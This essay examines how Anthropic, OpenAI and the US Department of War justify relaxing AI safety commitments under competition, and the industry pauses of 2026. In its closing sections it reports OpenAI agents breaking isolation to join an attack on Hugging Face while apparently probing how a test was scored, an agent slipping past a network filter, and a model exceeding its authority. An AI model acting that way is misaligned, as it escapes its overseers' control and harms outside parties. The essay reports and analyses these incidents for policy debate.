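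Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped the promise. Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem, in which one company cannot produce a good result alone. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore relaxed its rule based on a forecast, which OpenAI's clause does not allow.

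The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create a weapon far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It does not promise to hold back the model if it cannot make that argument.

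Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report, issued every three to six months, that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It describes the goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

The old rules had also become harder to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have required a formal argument about the dangers of misalignment. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. The company therefore rewrote its rules just as they were about to constrain it, though the timing doesn't prove that it did so to avoid being bound by them.

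GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the best defence of the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the roadmaps and reports still depend largely on Anthropic's account of itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

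Anthropic's right to amend its policy does not fully answer that objection. A researcher who joined because the company had promised to stop if necessary gains nothing from learning that it had also reserved the right to withdraw the promise. GovAI's defence is stronger when applied to the future than to the past, because nobody will now be misled about what Anthropic has committed to do.

### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

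Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by the summer. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
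- *Competitors are careful.* If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their standard of safety, and will delay until it does.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits the case the threat argument is about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It has said since April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the list.

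Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects under the two companies' policies. OpenAI must keep its ordinary safeguards unless it has firm evidence about a rival, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has firm evidence about its rivals. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Neither company's clause mentions China. For Anthropic, the competitor most likely to cancel the duty to delay is OpenAI, a much closer rival than any Chinese laboratory. Two American companies could therefore release each other from caution even if China were years behind. A politician who defended their speed by citing competition with China would be describing a different competition from the one in their rules.

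The first two promises also depend on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic uses the term for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July it clarified that a model would not cross this line if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That appears to be a comparison with progress without AI, which would not be enough to trigger the promises under the July wording.

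Anthropic has a separate procedure for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that it adds relatively little danger given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can approve the report only if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, also agree.

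This is a real check, stronger than anything in OpenAI's clause. But by using the word "unavoidably", Anthropic assumes part of what it would have to show. Some of the danger from other companies' models exists because those companies are trying to keep up with Anthropic. To decide how much of that danger it could avoid, Anthropic would have to estimate what they would do if it slowed down, which the policy does not require.

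An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and redactions hide information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request one. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

### The Department of War's standing instruction

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 goes further than either company's policy. The companies treat a careless rival as a reason for an exception, but Hegseth tells his department to accept, for any system and regardless of the evidence about it, that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

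Several of his instructions put this into practice. He wants the department to be able to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also orders officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military uses in their own terms.

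The memorandum's general statement does not distinguish between an office assistant, for which thirty days may be plenty, and a system that helps commanders choose targets, for which thirty days may be far too short. It also removes two safeguards at once, because a developer that knows its model's weaknesses can no longer rule out the uses it considers unsafe, and the department has less time to find those weaknesses itself. The remaining safeguard is the law, most of which lawmakers wrote before such systems existed.

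Speed is easier to justify in war than in commerce, and a soldier may well be safer with an imperfect tool than with none. But a commander who accepts a risk in battle usually knows which enemy he faces and what his equipment can do. Hegseth accepted the risk in advance for about three million people and for models that nobody had yet built.

| | OpenAI's section 4.3 | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure | Hegseth's memorandum |
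|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies on its own share being small | Nothing specific |
| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Comparison with competitors, benefits, and efforts to obtain regulation | None |
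| Who checks | Internal advisers, leadership and a board committee | Chief executive and a safety officer, plus board and trust if the argument is a major one | The department itself |
| Minimum safeguard | More protective than the rival | The company's own plans, with no fixed limit on risk | Requirements set by statute |
| Made public | Yes | Yes, with redactions | The policy is public |
| When it ends | Not stated | Not stated, but a new report is due every three to six months | Not stated |

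None of the three has an end date or a condition that would cancel the exception. American drug regulators, by contrast, can revoke an emergency authorisation, as they did with hydroxychloroquine. OpenAI could do the same by restoring its old safeguards once the rival had improved its own, and reviewing the exception every few months until then. That condition could not be met if the rival had released an open-weight model, because the copies would remain in use. In that case, OpenAI should at least have to show that people were still using the rival's model to do harm.

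### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry was going too fast (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents at OpenAI had attacked another company without being asked to. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

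He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could watch how it trains and tests its models. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

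Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that now an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

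That estimate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's condition that the democracies not slow down so much that they lose their lead over China. The lead averages about seven months, so if China kept up its present pace, a 12-month delay would put it five months ahead. ChinaTalk found that Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too, so a delay would reduce the lead by less, but even a 13-month lead, roughly what the United States might have without copying, would not be enough for a two-year delay. Amodei's larger benefit therefore depends on his third step, an agreement with China, or on export controls that slow Chinese laboratories much more than they do now.

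Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because he thinks the American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power rather than being a few months ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the limit itself. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard thinks Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant.

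The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also cap how fast AI improves itself, so that the process never becomes fully automatic, and slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities.

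He again rejects a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this view, the threat from a rival can justify some risk, but not unlimited risk. Anthropic's policy contains no such promise, only a statement that the company would strongly consider a pause.

The Straits Times reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but that Anthropic will start with 14 days and may extend the wait over time. Competition probably explains most of the difference, since a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. If a laboratory finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up 8% of that interval and the recommended wait a third to a half. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime,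 so progress would slow by less than that.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind both essays. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract talented people and other companies then copy those practices. Zvi replies that this strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices at the top may still be inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set an example without leading, though less effectively. These concessions weaken the case for taking extra risks to stay in front.

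### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head the other leading companies, expressed support for the first essay, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too.

President Trump refused to slow down. Kumari reports his view that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejected a moratorium, but Amodei had not asked for one. The first of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, would hardly delay a new model, and neither Trump nor Johnson addressed this proposal for outside inspection.

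Trump says that America must win the race, but he appears to have accepted in principle that checking the models is compatible with winning it. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and an external auditor. Amodei notes that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

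In Beijing, the essay's insistence on keeping an American lead overshadowed its offer of cooperation. Alberto reports that the *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. This reaction was predictable because Amodei's plan combines safety talks with firm export controls, so China would be negotiating with a country that was openly trying to keep it behind. He could reply that China has more reason to accept limits if it can't win a race, but someone in Beijing might equally conclude that the limits were a way to keep China behind permanently.

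### Whether competition makes restraint impossible

In the second half of 2026, both leading American companies held back while competing fiercely with each other. This is some evidence against the claim, often made by advocates of speed, that no company can hold back while others continue.

OpenAI's first pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

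In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in OpenAI's training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. A second pause followed in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

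Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up.

| Company | Decision | Length | Main reason |
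|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training aimed at deployment | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Delayed its largest training run | Until 28 August | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Paused other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it has better safeguards | Agent reached an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Missed its October release | Model exceeded its authority in tests |
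| Anthropic | Delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |
| Anthropic | Paused general release of new advanced models | From November | Safety work had to catch up |

These decisions refute the claim that competition makes *any* restraint impossible. They also count against the fear behind version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, that a developer who stops will quickly lose its place, because neither company collapsed or dropped out of the leading group.

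The pauses did some harm, but it is hard to measure. While GPT-6.1 stayed in the laboratory, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI had no newer model to compete with them. It could still sell its existing models. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, compared with more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. Those figures are uncertain, and revenue might have grown faster without the pauses, but they give no sign of a commercial disaster. The two-week pause would have reduced a seven-month American lead over China by at most about 7%, even if every American laboratory had stopped completely and China had not slowed.

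Anthropic's delay also brought some measurable benefits. The Straits Times reports that it allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that count doesn't measure how serious they were. Anthropic had just gone public at $83 a share, and the price had fallen below that a week before the announcement. On the morning of the announcement it rose about 8% to nearly $99. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down.

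OpenAI's decisions are limited evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, because it had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had broken into another firm, and it faced questions from a Senate committee and federal regulators. A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, since a customer could be liable for what it does. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 even if it cared only about profit. A harder test is whether a company would hold back a model that customers want and that works well for them but puts strangers at risk.

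The August pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing its main new product, GPT-6 Astra. The release began on 3 September, less than a week after the company restarted its largest training run. OpenAI had just rated the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, but it was also short, and the company chose it when its models were among the best in the world. Nobody yet knows whether either company would hold back for a year, or do so after a less careful rival had overtaken it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework in January 2027 on the pace of research. That month it must also decide whether its safety work has progressed far enough to begin training the next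 model.
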